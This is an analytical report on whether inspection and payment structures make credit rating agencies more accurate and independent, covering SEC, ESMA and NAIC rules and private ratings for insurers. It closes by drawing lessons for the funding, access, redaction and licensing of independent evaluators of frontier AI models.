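Nilsson's *Legislative pressure and credit rating agency behavior* (2021) covered a longer period, from 2000 to 2019, and found that market reactions to agencies' announcements shrank as the EU put more legislative pressure on the agencies. He thinks agencies became more cautious and released information more slowly, so markets already knew more of it by the time it was announced. This would be a poor result for lawmakers who had criticised agencies for reacting too late.

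The EU also wanted investors to stop reacting automatically to downgrades. Success would weaken price reactions even if the ratings were as good as ever. A weaker reaction can therefore mean either that a policy failed to make ratings informative or that it succeeded in making investors think for themselves, and prices alone cannot show which.

### Government debt

Klusak, Alsakka and ap Gwilym (2019), in *The impact of ESMA regulatory identifiers on the quality of ratings*, found almost the opposite pattern for ratings of governments. They studied 823 rating announcements by Fitch, Moody's and S&P on 70 countries between 2006 and 2016. They compared announcements before and after 30 April 2012, when ESMA began to require a label showing whether a rating came from analysts inside the EU or in an approved country outside it.

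The measure is the spread, the extra interest that a government pays compared with the United States. An informative upgrade should narrow the spread, and an informative downgrade should widen it. The table gives the average effect of a one-notch rating change, in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point).

| Rating change | Before the labels | After the labels |
|---|---|---|
| S&P upgrade | Narrowed by 10.3 | Widened by 0.7 |
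| Moody's upgrade | Narrowed by 9.7 | Widened by 0.5 |
| Fitch upgrade | No clear effect | Widened by 2.4 |
| Moody's downgrade | No clear effect | Widened by 14.8 |

Upgrades had become less informative, while Moody's downgrades had become more informative. Klusak and colleagues describe this as consistent with greater conservatism. But an agency that rates too low out of caution should issue less informative downgrades and perhaps more informative upgrades, which is what Jones and colleagues reported for banks. S&P's downgrades fit conservatism better, since in a separate test their effect fell from about 12.5 to 3.5 basis points per notch.

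It is also hard to see why a label would change the value of an upgrade. The labels were introduced ten months after ESMA took over and during a debt crisis, so the study measures the difference between two periods more than the effect of the rule.

The study also compares ratings from analysts inside and outside the EU, which bears more directly on supervision. ESMA directly supervises analysts inside the EU, but for analysts elsewhere it relies more on local regulators and on the agency that endorses the rating. If direct supervision improved ratings, those from EU analysts should have been more informative after 2012. This was true of Moody's upgrades but not of S&P's, which were less informative when its analysts worked in the EU.

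This comparison has the advantage that both groups of analysts worked in the same years. But EU law required the non-EU countries to have equally strict rules, so the difference in supervision may have been small. Some samples were also tiny, with only seven negative announcements by Moody's analysts in the EU.

Alsakka and ap Gwilym worked on all three of these studies of ESMA's period of supervision, two of bank ratings and one of government ratings. The studies are therefore not three independent checks, though this does not make their results wrong. The differences between their results are more striking because much the same team produced them.

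### Asset-backed securities

Most of the studies leave out structured finance, where the failures of 2007 were worst. Dimitrov and colleagues chose corporate bonds partly because the bonds are similar to each other and the data are good, and they warn that their results may not apply to structured finance. deHaan found no decline in the quality of corporate ratings even during the crisis, so most of the studies have tested the reforms on the ratings that needed the least improvement.

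*The Impact of Regulatory Changes on Rating Shopping and Rating Catering Behavior* (Karimov, Kara and colleagues, 2025) is an exception. It covers 12,469 slices of European asset-backed securities issued between 1998 and 2018, and looks for signs that issuers got inflated ratings through rating shopping or through catering, in which an agency adjusts its rating to what the issuer expects.

Karimov and colleagues took it as a sign of catering when every agency gave a slice the same rating. Agencies that judge a complicated security independently should sometimes disagree, so perfect agreement may mean that they all aimed at the rating the issuer wanted. Investors who suspect this will demand a higher yield. The researchers found that investors treated agreement as a risk before the reforms but not afterwards.

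Signs of ratings shopping persisted, particularly for slices with few published ratings. Since 2013, EU issuers have had to obtain and disclose at least two ratings for a structured security. An issuer that asks three agencies can still leave out the least favourable opinion. Many securities also had two ratings before the rule.

This is the closest any of these studies comes to measuring independence, but it measures investors' suspicions, which may be mistaken. Agencies can agree on a rating because the security is easy to judge. Investors may also have stopped worrying because the worst securities had disappeared from the market. Karimov and colleagues do not settle how much of the change came from regulation and how much from the crisis.

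Rating agencies in the United States have disagreed more often since Dodd-Frank. *Structural Drivers of Credit Rating Uncertainty* (Duanmu and McBrayer, 2024) compared ratings of non-financial companies and their new bonds with those from an earlier period. Disagreements were 8.7% more likely for company ratings and 12.3% more likely for new bond ratings after the law. This is encouraging if agreement is a sign of catering. But agencies would also disagree more if only some had become excessively cautious, or if their ratings contained more errors.

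### What else changed

Several developments besides inspection could have produced these results:

| Development | When | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|
| Damage to agencies' reputations | From July 2007 | Investors react less to ratings |
| Recovery of US companies | From mid-2009 | Ratings look low because finances improve faster |
| Easier lawsuits in the United States | July 2010 | Agencies rate lower or wait longer to upgrade |
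| Removal of ratings from US financial rules | Mostly 2011 to 2013 | Downgrades force fewer investors to sell |
| Euro area debt crisis | From 2010 | Bank ratings fall, and markets react to other news |

The recovery is a particular problem for the US results. As Nilsson explains, agencies try to rate companies over a whole business cycle and give little weight to changes that may be temporary. In a recovery, a company's profits can therefore improve well before its rating does. In a model based on current profits, the agency will then appear to have become too strict, even if its approach has not changed.

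Dimitrov and colleagues checked for this by repeating their tests around the 2001 recession. They found lower ratings and more false warnings after that recession too, before the Dodd-Frank Act existed. Two of their main results can therefore arise without the act, although the Enron scandal had also put agencies under pressure at that time. The weaker share price reaction to downgrades and the link with Fitch's market share did not appear after 2001, so these are better evidence that something new happened in 2010.

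They also tried different starting dates for the reform. The odds of a false warning were 1.42 times greater with a start date of December 2009, 1.84 times greater with July 2010, and 2.19 times greater with May 2011. They argue that the effect grew as the act became more certain to pass. Ratings that fell further behind as the recovery strengthened could produce the same pattern.

Removing ratings from financial rules mainly affects the market tests, because the old rules forced many institutions to sell bonds downgraded to junk. Dodd-Frank required federal agencies to stop relying on ratings. The SEC's new rules took effect in September 2011, and those of the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, took effect in January 2013. With fewer forced sales, prices would fall less after a downgrade, even if the downgrade was just as informative as before.

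Investors may also have turned to other information. *Credit ratings and management earnings forecasts* (2025) found that bond prices reacted more to companies' own earnings forecasts after the rule for national banks changed. Investors who already know from a forecast that a company is in trouble will learn less from its downgrade.

Legal liability certainly affected how agencies behaved. Dodd-Frank made them liable as experts for ratings that appeared in the registration documents for new bonds. They responded by refusing to let issuers include their ratings, and the market for asset-backed securities froze until the SEC suspended the requirement to disclose ratings in those securities' registration documents. The working paper on upgrades also suggests that the threat of lawsuits mattered, because agencies delayed upgrades mainly in industries where litigation was most likely. There is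 no obvious reason why inspection would produce that pattern.

### How much inspection the studies could have captured

The US study by Dimitrov and colleagues covers a period with very little SEC inspection. The SEC had begun annual examinations but did not publish its first report on all ten agencies until September 2011, about eight months before the data end. It appointed the first director of its Office of Credit Ratings on 15 June 2012, according to the *Office of Credit Ratings* page, two weeks after the last rating in the sample. It adopted its main rules for agencies under Dodd-Frank only in August 2014. The study therefore mostly measures how agencies responded to a new law and the threat of lawsuits.

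deHaan's data run to the end of 2013, so they include the office's first year and a half. But he treats everything from July 2009 onwards as one period, and the improvement he found had already begun during the crisis.

The European data cover almost five years of ESMA's supervision but hardly any of its fines. ESMA's first fine, in June 2015, came only a year before the data end and was against DBRS, whose ratings were not in the sample. Jones and colleagues suggest that European agencies reacted differently because ESMA had been more active than the SEC in the period they studied. As evidence they list five fines, but ESMA imposed four of them after the period ended. The SEC settled with S&P for $58 million during that period.

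Even with few penalties, supervision may have changed agencies' behaviour, because they expected fines or because supervisors were asking questions. But the small number of penalties means that these studies cannot show whether the larger fines since 2016 have made a difference.

The main problem is the lack of a comparison group, which a longer sample would not solve. The SEC examines every registered agency every year, and ESMA took over supervision of all EU agencies on the same day. Researchers can therefore only compare ratings before and after the reforms and guess what would have happened without inspection.

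The SEC could create a comparison group without exempting any agency from inspection. It could choose at random which types of rating to examine most closely at each agency, for example company ratings at one and municipal ratings at another, and tell the agencies in advance. If closer examination improves ratings, the chosen types should perform better than the others over the next few years. With only ten agencies, the SEC would have to repeat this for several years to get a clear answer, and it would eventually have to publish its choices so that outsiders could check the result.

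### Lower ratings and independence

Even a well-designed test of accuracy would not establish whether agencies had become more independent. Neither Dimitrov and colleagues nor Jones and colleagues included the fees borrowers paid to agencies in their models. They measured how agencies treated borrowers on average, which does not show whether an agency favoured some clients over others.

Suppose an agency has 100 clients, ten of which bring in most of its revenue. After a reform, it lowers the ratings of the 90 small clients by one notch to look strict and raises those of the ten large clients by one notch to keep their business. Its average rating falls by 0.8 notches. If some of the small clients drop below investment grade and survive, false warnings rise. The agency would appear more conservative, although the advantage it gives its large clients has grown by two notches.

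## Whether paying clients still get better ratings

Researchers test whether payment influences ratings by comparing similar debt that agencies rated under different financial incentives. Much of this research uses data from before agencies faced regular inspection. The main evidence from the inspection years concerns private ratings, which US life insurers have bought in growing numbers since about 2018. Private ratings appear to be one to three notches higher than public ratings of equally risky debt.

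### What happened when agencies changed who paid

S&P charged investors until July 1974, then began charging issuers, four years after Moody's did. *Did Government Regulations Lower Credit Rating Quality?* (Behr, Kisgen and Taillard, 2014) summarizes a finding by Jiang and colleagues that S&P's ratings rose to the level of Moody's after the switch. Moody's is a useful comparison because it charged issuers before and after S&P switched.

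S&P may have been too harsh before, so higher ratings are not necessarily inflated. But two other studies in the same summary found that ratings were more accurate when investors paid for them. *Market Knows Best* (Drexler and Polacek, 2026) also cites work by Efing and Hau that linked inflated ratings to ties between issuers and agencies.

Egan-Jones is a more recent test case. Investors were paying for its ratings when the SEC registered it in 2007, and Bruno and colleagues found that their quality did not decline afterwards. Egan-Jones has since built a large business in private ratings, where even investors may want inflated ratings.

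### Why insurers want high ratings

The NAIC, the state insurance regulators' association, converts each agency's rating of a bond into an NAIC grade, which determines how much capital an insurer must hold against the bond. It treats private and public ratings alike.

Until 2021 the NAIC used six broad grades, so an insurer held the same capital against an A- bond as against a AAA one. Insurers could earn more interest without holding more capital by choosing the riskiest bonds within each grade. In 2017 the NAIC proposed a scale of about 20 steps, which took effect at the end of 2021. Insurers that had bought the riskiest bonds in each grade faced the largest increases in required capital. They could avoid these increases by buying safer bonds or by finding an agency that would rate the risky ones higher.

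Drexler and Polacek found that these insurers increased their use of private ratings more than others did. Large insurers among them had begun to do so by 2018, before the new charges applied. If insurers bought private ratings only to keep borrowers' information confidential, as many say they do, the two groups should have behaved alike. Insurers more willing to take risks might also have moved into private lending for its higher returns, and so needed private ratings. That would explain some of the pattern even if they weren't trying to reduce the capital they had to hold.

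Life insurers' privately rated holdings grew tenfold over the period and reached $478 billion in 2025, or 8% of their general account assets. The number of private ratings in the filings the NAIC reviewed rose from 3,879 in 2023 to 8,229 in 2024, according to the Structured Finance Association's *Private Ratings in Focus as Private Credit Market Grows* (2025).

### Whether privately rated bonds default more often

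Drexler and Polacek, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, studied about 86,000 securities that life insurers held between 2020 and 2025, about 10,000 of which had private ratings. Insurers earned 1.26 percentage points more on newly bought bonds with private ratings than on similar bonds with public ones, so investors evidently considered the privately rated bonds riskier or less attractive in some other way.

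The extra yield could exaggerate rating inflation, because investors also demand more interest on bonds that are hard to sell, and ratings do not measure how easily a bond can be sold. Drexler and Polacek therefore measured defaults directly, and separately measured how much a bond's price moved when investors traded it.

| Measure | Privately rated bonds compared with publicly rated ones |
|---|---|
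| Yield when the insurer bought the bond | 1.26 percentage points higher |
| Default rate, all grades | 0.5 percentage points higher, equivalent to about one notch |
| Default rate, investment grade only | 1.3 percentage points higher, equivalent to about three notches |
| Cost of selling an entire bond issue | An extra discount equivalent to 0.5 percentage points of yield |

The gap is largest for investment-grade ratings, which most institutional investors want their bonds to have. But the study covers only six years, and a few bad years in one kind of private lending could have produced many of the defaults.

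Researchers at Columbia University reached a similar result using impairments, which insurers record when they no longer expect to recover a bond's full value. Private ratings were two to three notches higher than public ratings of debt with the same risk of impairment, according to The Royal Gazette, so a private BBB was about as risky as a public BB+ or BB. The researchers also found that agencies downgraded privately rated bonds less often, although more of them went bad.

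The Columbia researchers estimated that life insurers might need $45 billion more capital, Institutional Investor reports. KBRA, one of the main sellers of private ratings, objected that this was "a modelled sensitivity, not ... an observed shortfall", according to Private Equity Wire. The researchers had converted the difference in impairments into two rating notches and applied that difference to every privately rated bond. KBRA said the researchers' strongest evidence came from speculative-grade bonds, which are a small part of the market.

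KBRA's objection weakens the capital estimate more than it weakens the finding that private ratings are too high. Drexler and Polacek found the larger gap in investment grade, where KBRA considers the Columbia evidence weak. Both studies found inflated ratings, but they differ on where the inflation is worst.

Neither study isolates the effect of payment, because agencies charge for public ratings too. Private ratings differ in that few people see them and the buyer is often an insurer, which can hold less capital if the rating is high. The Columbia data also do not identify the agencies, so they cannot show whether a few agencies account for most of the rating inflation.

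### The NAIC's comparison of 109 securities

The NAIC had already looked at 109 securities that moved from its own assessment to a private rating in 2023. About 97% of them ended up with a better grade, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Private Asset Graders Might Be Easy Graders* (2024).

The DESK's *Rules & Ratings* reports that the average improvement was 2.74 notches. It was 3.01 notches at small agencies and 1.9 at large ones, which implies that small agencies rated about three quarters of the securities. In 17 cases the private rating moved a security from speculative to investment grade.

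Fitch used these figures in a report that criticised smaller agencies. KBRA replied that the NAIC had withdrawn its own report and that the 109 securities were a small sample of the 8,152 privately rated ones insurers held. Fitch answered that it had also relied on earlier NAIC studies with similar conclusions and that it would update its analysis if the NAIC published new data. Both agencies had a commercial interest in the argument, since Fitch was presenting itself as the more reliable choice.

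The way securities entered the sample is a bigger problem than its small size. An insurer that already has an NAIC assessment has little reason to replace it with a lower private rating. Even if agencies were harsher than the NAIC as often as they were more generous, insurers would switch mostly when the agency was more generous, so nearly every switch would produce a better grade. The 97% figure is therefore very weak evidence about the other private ratings.

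The difference between small and large agencies is more informative, because insurers had the same reason to switch in both cases. But small agencies may have rated more unusual debt, on which analysts disagree more. The comparison also cannot show whether the agencies were too generous or the NAIC too strict. The later studies of defaults and impairments are better evidence because they are based on what happened to the bonds.

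### Egan-Jones and its 3,200 private ratings

Stenlund (2026), in *Kreditvärdering växer snabbt under boomen*, reports that Egan-Jones issued more than 3,200 ratings for private deals in 2025 with about 25 analysts. That is about 128 per analyst, or one every two working days, and each analyst also has to sit on committees and review older ratings. Sean Egan, the firm's founder, defends the business.

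The workload leaves little time to question information from the borrower, although a fast agency may be efficient and many private deals are similar. Egan-Jones has also settled an SEC case over a rating that its founder helped to raise while trying to keep a client.

Egan-Jones has one insurer client large enough to matter to the whole firm. It publicly criticised the SEC's refusal to waive the 10% limit on revenue from that client, according to Bloomberg Law's *Egan-Jones Criticizes SEC Over Client Concentration Limits* (2026).

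Egan-Jones had told the SEC that the insurer's request for extra ratings was unusual and unlikely to recur. The SEC reasoned that if the situation was so rare, the limit would not interfere with the agency's normal business, so Egan-Jones did not need an exemption. The SEC had set the limit in 2007 because it thought an agency would struggle to stay impartial if it could lose a client that large.

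Egan-Jones had also defended its resources in a letter while the SEC considered its bid to rate government debt and asset-backed securities, according to Alternative Credit Investor's *Egan-Jones defends resources after SEC questions ratings ability* (2026). Egan-Jones pointed out that the SEC's refusal in August did not affect its existing registrations or its recognition by the NAIC. So insurers can still use its private ratings of company debt to calculate their capital.

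### The NAIC's power to challenge a rating

The NAIC has tightened its rules on private ratings in stages. Since 2022, insurers have had to submit the rating agency's written reasons for each private rating. Since 2024, an insurer that cannot do so has had to treat the bond as if it were rated CCC, which carries a capital charge of 23.8%.

Sources differ on when the NAIC adopted its power to challenge individual ratings. It was in August 2024 according to KBRA's *Private Credit*, but on 19 November according to the minutes in the NAIC's *Invested Assets (E) Task Force* (2026). The NAIC had planned to start using the power in January 2026 but needed new software. The basic system was working by August 2026.

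Sonnichsen, Oppenheim and Dunne (2026), in *How Insurance Regulators Ensure Insurers Have Enough Money to Pay Claims*, explain the procedure:

1. A state regulator or an NAIC analyst identifies a rating that seems unreasonable.
2. A committee of NAIC analysts decides whether to put the security under review.
3. The NAIC asks the insurers that hold it for information, which they must supply within 45 days, or 90 with an extension.
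4. NAIC analysts assess the security and discuss their analysis with the insurer, which can bring in the agency.
5. The committee chooses its own grade. It can proceed only if the agency's rating differs by at least three notches.
6. A group of state regulators hears both sides and votes on whether to stop using the rating.

If the regulators reject the rating, the insurer can use another agency's rating if one exists. Otherwise it must use the NAIC's grade.

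The three-notch threshold protects agencies from challenges over ordinary differences of opinion, but it also lets an agency inflate a rating by two notches without risk of rejection. For example, if an agency rated a bond BBB- when it deserved BB, an insurer could calculate its capital as if the bond were investment grade. The one notch of inflation that Drexler and Polacek estimate across all grades would also fall below the threshold, although it could greatly reduce capital across an insurer's whole portfolio.

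The NAIC expects to use the power only in the most egregious cases, so the power is a poor remedy for slight but widespread ratings inflation. Reviewing each agency's ratings as a group could detect such inflation more easily, because errors too small to prove in one case become visible across hundreds.

### The NAIC's plan to vet agencies

The NAIC is developing such a review. In May 2026 PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC), a consulting firm the NAIC had hired, presented a draft framework for testing whether the same grade means the same risk at different agencies.

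Under the draft, the NAIC would choose groups of securities and compare their defaults, losses and rating changes. Where it found a high risk of inconsistency, its own analysts would rate a sample of the securities and discuss the agency's methodology. Existing providers would keep their status provisionally for 36 months while the NAIC assessed them.

The agencies supported the aim but disagreed about the tests:

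- Fitch wanted the NAIC to judge each agency by its own record of defaults, without comparing its ratings with those of rivals.
- Moody's thought that a three-notch tolerance was too wide and could encourage rating shopping.
- S&P warned that penalising unusual opinions would push agencies towards the same view, so that they all made the same mistakes.
- KBRA said that a short record or a new methodology should not by itself count against an agency.

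Each position suits the agency that holds it. Fitch has a long record of defaults, while KBRA is newer and does much of its business in private ratings. But S&P's warning is serious, because before 2007 agencies gave little weight to the possibility of a nationwide fall in house prices. A test based on defaults avoids much of the problem, because an agency with an unusual opinion passes if the opinion proves right.

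The Pinpoint Policy Institute objected that federal law bars both the SEC and the states from regulating rating methodologies. The chair of the NAIC's working group replied that it would not tell agencies how to rate and was only becoming a more responsible user of ratings. Still, an agency that earns much of its revenue from insurers may find it hard to keep a methodology the NAIC dislikes.

The regulators also disagreed with agencies about confidential information. Moody's wanted the NAIC to consider only cases that the SEC had fully decided. An Iowa regulator asked how the NAIC could rely on SEC supervision if it had to wait years to use the findings. Under Moody's proposal, the NAIC would face much the same problem as an investor reading the SEC's anonymous reports.

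On 12 August 2026 the working group sent the framework back to NAIC staff and PwC for revision. Pacific Credit Rating, which the SEC had registered in January, was seeking recognition, but NAIC staff recommended waiting until the framework was ready. In September the NAIC was pursuing further checks on insurers' $1.2 trillion of private credit (Rodriguez, 2026, *NAIC targets $1.2 trillion in insurer private credit with tighter solvency rules*). It also defended its supervision in a reply to Senator Elizabeth Warren (Claims Journal, 2026, *Insurance Regulators Defend State-Led Model in Reply to Warren*).

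### How competition can make ratings better or worse

Moody's, S&P and Fitch held 98.8% of outstanding ratings in 2007 and 94.15% at the end of 2023, so their rivals' combined share rose from 1.2% to 5.85%.

In private ratings, however, specialised firms had about seven eighths of the market in 2023. They rated about 7,000 private securities that year, up from about 2,000 in 2019, while the three large agencies rated about 1,000 in both years, according to IMF figures that Institutional Investor reports.

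Competition can improve ratings when investors choose the agency and can compare agencies' records. A new agency has to show that it predicts defaults well, and an established one may lose customers if it becomes careless. Rival analysts can also criticise a rating they think is wrong.

When the issuer chooses, more competition gives it more opinions to choose from. Suppose each agency makes honest errors and is equally likely to rate one notch too low, correctly, or one notch too high. If the issuer always picks the highest rating, the average error depends on how many agencies it asks:

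| Agencies asked | Average error in the chosen rating |
|---|---|
| One | None |
| Two | 0.44 notches too high |
| Three | 0.67 notches too high |
| Four | 0.79 notches too high |

Agencies may then make matters worse by relaxing their standards to win business. Competition also makes a good reputation less valuable. Behr and colleagues call the overall evidence on competition mixed.

Private ratings have the disadvantages of competition and few of its benefits. The buyer can choose among agencies, but rivals and other investors usually cannot see the rating. Drexler and Polacek cite research by Harris and colleagues suggesting that new agencies may have offered favourable private ratings to gain market share while insurers were looking for ways to offset higher capital charges.

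### Whether official recognition lowers quality

Government rules can also weaken competition by guaranteeing agencies customers regardless of the quality of their ratings. The SEC's June 1975 rule on brokers' capital did this for Moody's, S&P and Fitch, the only agencies it recognised, and new agencies then had trouble entering the market.

Behr and colleagues tested whether Moody's ratings became worse. They compared defaults through the end of 1987 among corporate bonds that Moody's had rated by May 1975 and those it rated between July 1975 and December 1978. If standards had not changed, Baa bonds (Moody's equivalent of BBB) from the two periods should have defaulted at about the same rate.

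Before adjusting for ratings, the later bonds' default rate was 4.28 percentage points higher than the earlier bonds' rate of 2.18%. The difference was somewhat smaller, but still clear, among bonds with the same rating. When each group was followed for ten years instead, the gap was between 5.3 and 5.8 points.

Investment-grade bonds from the later period were also 8 percentage points more likely to fall to speculative grade. The difference was 19.5 points for Baa bonds, which are at the bottom of investment grade, where an issuer gains most from a generous rating. Defaults also increased more among small companies, whose failures do less damage to an agency's reputation.

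Moody's ratings had become too high in general, but they still ranked bonds in the right order, with bonds in each lower grade defaulting more often than those in the grade above.

Moody's had started charging issuers in 1970, so the timing helps separate the effect of recognition from that of the change in who paid. Tests using false starting dates did not produce similar results. Both groups went through the 1981–82 recession, so it should not have affected only one of them.

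But the earlier group included bonds that had already survived the recession of 1973 and 1974, whereas the later group consisted of new issues. Investors may also have accepted riskier kinds of borrower in the late 1970s, and Moody's may have failed to recognise the extra risk. The study also cannot separate the effect of greater demand for ratings from that of the barriers to new agencies, since the SEC created both at once.

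The results are still a good reason to worry about official recognition without a check on quality. The NAIC's system resembles the 1975 rules in that any registered agency can sell ratings that lower the capital an insurer must hold. Insurers have more agencies to choose from than brokers had in 1975, but that also gives them more opportunity to shop for favorable ratings.

### Letting someone else choose the agency

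The most direct way to stop issuers from rewarding generous ratings is to let a public body choose the agency. The SEC's 2012 study considered this system for structured finance. The issuer would still pay, but it could not threaten to take its next deal to another agency.

Suppose an agency receives 30% of all new deals whatever ratings it gives. Neither inflating ratings nor doing careful work would win it more deals, so the public body would need to give more deals to agencies with better records. That is difficult when defaults take years to appear. Agencies might also lobby the body, and investors might treat its choice as a government endorsement.

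Under a system of assigned ratings, an issuer could still buy a second rating and advertise whichever was higher. Investors could protect themselves by giving more weight to the assigned rating, but only those who wanted an accurate rating would have reason to do so. The SEC has not adopted the system.

Rotation, a milder reform, limits how long an agency can rate the same issuer. An agency has less reason to please a client it must soon give up, and its successor may expose its mistakes. But the new agency has to learn about the issuer from scratch, and rotation is hard to organise when three firms dominate the market. The issuer may also choose a successor known for generous ratings.

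The EU adopted rotation in 2013 only for resecuritisations, which are backed by slices of other securities. An agency can generally rate new resecuritisations backed by assets from the same originator for no more than four years. The rule covers the kind of product that failed badly in 2007 and 2008, but does not apply to most ratings.

### Making investors pay

The main argument for returning to subscriptions is that investors who pay for ratings usually want to know if a bond is likely to default. Research on S&P's switch in 1974 supports this argument. In practice, though, a subscriber can pass a rating to others who have not paid. Behr and colleagues note that the spread of photocopying may have led agencies to start charging issuers, and ratings are even easier to copy now.

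A compulsory levy on investors could solve that problem, but somebody would have to divide the money among agencies. If investors chose the agencies themselves, large insurers and funds would have the most influence. Lawmakers in the United States and the EU did not require investors to pay.

Having investors pay for ratings makes agencies more independent only if investors gain more from an accurate rating than from a generous one. But insurers pay for many private ratings and still gain from high ones. Changing who pays may therefore achieve little unless regulators also change how they use ratings.

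### Ending or adjusting official reliance

If ratings no longer determined how much capital insurers and banks must hold, those firms would have less reason to want inflated ones. Rating agencies would have to persuade customers that their analysis was useful. Federal agencies have largely removed ratings from their rules, as Dodd-Frank required. But the law did not cover state insurance regulators, who kept the system the NAIC had adopted in 2004, as the NAIC's *Rating Agencies* explains.

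Agency ratings are hard to replace. A regulator can assess each bond itself, but that requires many analysts. It can let insurers assess their own bonds, but insurers have an even stronger interest in a low estimate of risk than an agency does. Market prices react quickly, but they also reflect how easily investors can sell a bond, and many private loans have no market price.

For example, the NAIC decided in February 2023 to stop relying on ratings for collateralized loan obligations (CLOs), which are securities backed by pools of company loans, and to model their risk itself. It then repeatedly postponed the change. After studying the NAIC's model, the American Academy of Actuaries recommended that the NAIC keep using ratings. In August 2026 the NAIC proposed doing so and asked for public comment.

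The academy also proposed requiring extra capital for CLO slices that make up 4% or less of a deal and are rated at the bottom of investment grade or lower. Losses only slightly higher than expected can wipe out a slice this thin. So a regulator can keep using ratings but require more capital where a mistake would do the most damage.

Bank supervisors in the EU and Britain adjust for differences between agencies. According to Fitch's comments to the NAIC, they compare each agency's three-year default rates with a standard range for each level of risk. They use this comparison and other evidence to decide how much capital each rating requires. If one agency's BBB borrowers defaulted as often as other agencies' BB borrowers, supervisors could treat its BBB ratings as BB.

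Under that system, an agency that inflated its ratings would eventually lose the advantage it was selling. Supervisors would not have to prove why an analyst chose a particular rating or tell the agency to change its methodology. The correction would still come years late, and an agency with few rated borrowers might have too few defaults for a reliable comparison. Private ratings would need a separate comparison, because otherwise an agency could use a good record on public ratings to sell generous private ones.

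## What the record implies for inspecting AI evaluators

AI evaluators are organisations that test AI models for dangerous abilities or behaviour, such as helping a user break into computer systems or deceiving the people who oversee the model. They need the developer's permission to test frontier models, the most capable ones, before release. OpenAI has supported independent tests of early versions of its models since it launched GPT-4. In autumn 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let some evaluators work inside their offices.

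### Who pays, who grants access and who controls publication

In September 2026 Anthropic engaged Accenture, a consulting firm, to test its models and safeguards. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic pays for the work directly, although Anthropic said in the announcement that pooled or government money would be better. Accenture is also the largest corporate user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic's money may matter little to a firm of Accenture's size but a great deal to Faculty, the Accenture business that leads the work.

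In October, Anthropic gave "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit evaluator. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and not depend on it financially or operationally.

OpenAI followed in November, reaching agreements with four evaluators: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on disclosing conflicts of interest and on cooling-off periods. Transluce, a nonprofit, takes no fee, but OpenAI covers its computing costs. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly turned OpenAI down, but an evaluator that hopes a developer will buy it has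 a reason to please that developer.

The table compares three of the agreements. The details come from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Mowshowitz.

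| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Staff whom OpenAI must approve, for six weeks | Six people, for four months |
| Access | Internal tools, on Anthropic's equipment | A handful of models and selected internal tests; OpenAI decides on further requests | Selected models, training data and monitoring records |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto but can require some redactions | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce may not publish results on internal-only models | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |

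OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also promised employee-like access. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), critics said the agreements fall well short of this. For example, none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal messages, and Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company has not pre-approved. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

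Redactions can remove much of what a reader needs to judge a finding. In November METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR reported that it could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to keep the information from rival developers. METR had the right to disclose that material had been redacted, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

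METR has publicly criticised the evidence of a developer it depends on. In May, METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. It criticised the small sample in a staff survey and noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". An evaluator that wanted only to please its client would probably not have published this, although criticising the evidence harms the client less than rejecting the conclusion would.

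### Whether anyone inspects the evaluators

No public body appears to inspect the organisations that test frontier models. If Transluce disagrees with OpenAI about access or redactions, it can appeal to OpenAI's executives and then to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will receive Transluce's unredacted report, but it oversees OpenAI, not Transluce.

Some lawmakers want governments to license evaluators. LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes several plans:

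- A Connecticut law passed in 2026 lets the state's consumer-protection department approve up to five private verifiers, whose certificates would help developers in court.
- The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would make the largest developers hire licensed verifiers that report to federal overseers.
- A California bill would have shielded developers from some lawsuits if they met an accredited private body's standards, but it failed.

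A regulator can license an evaluator without inspecting it. The SEC recognised rating agencies for three decades before it began to examine them, and Moody's ratings became less accurate after recognition.

Other rules will increase demand for evaluators. Illinois will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Signatories to the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI are expected to have qualified outsiders evaluate models that pose systemic risks. There are exceptions for models similar to ones already judged safe, and for developers that search for a qualified evaluator and cannot find one.

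Evaluators can also disclose their conflicts of interest. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that AEF-1, a voluntary standard, requires evaluators to disclose conflicts such as financial dependence on a developer. The paper recommends that lead auditors hold no shares in the company they audit, but would let other team members hold shares they disclose, because many experts own them. *Audit Cards* (2025) proposes a checklist that includes whether the developer has paid the evaluator before. Disclosure lets readers discount a report, but nobody checks whether the disclosures are complete.

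### Whether rating agencies are the right comparison

*Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*, an early proposal for licensed private regulators, draws lessons from rating agencies, including the weak effect of SEC reports that don't name individual agencies. Other work describes similar conflicts of interest without relying on the comparison. LawAI objects that developers would choose and pay their verifiers, and *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures* (2024) warns that developers may select especially favourable auditors, a form of rating shopping.

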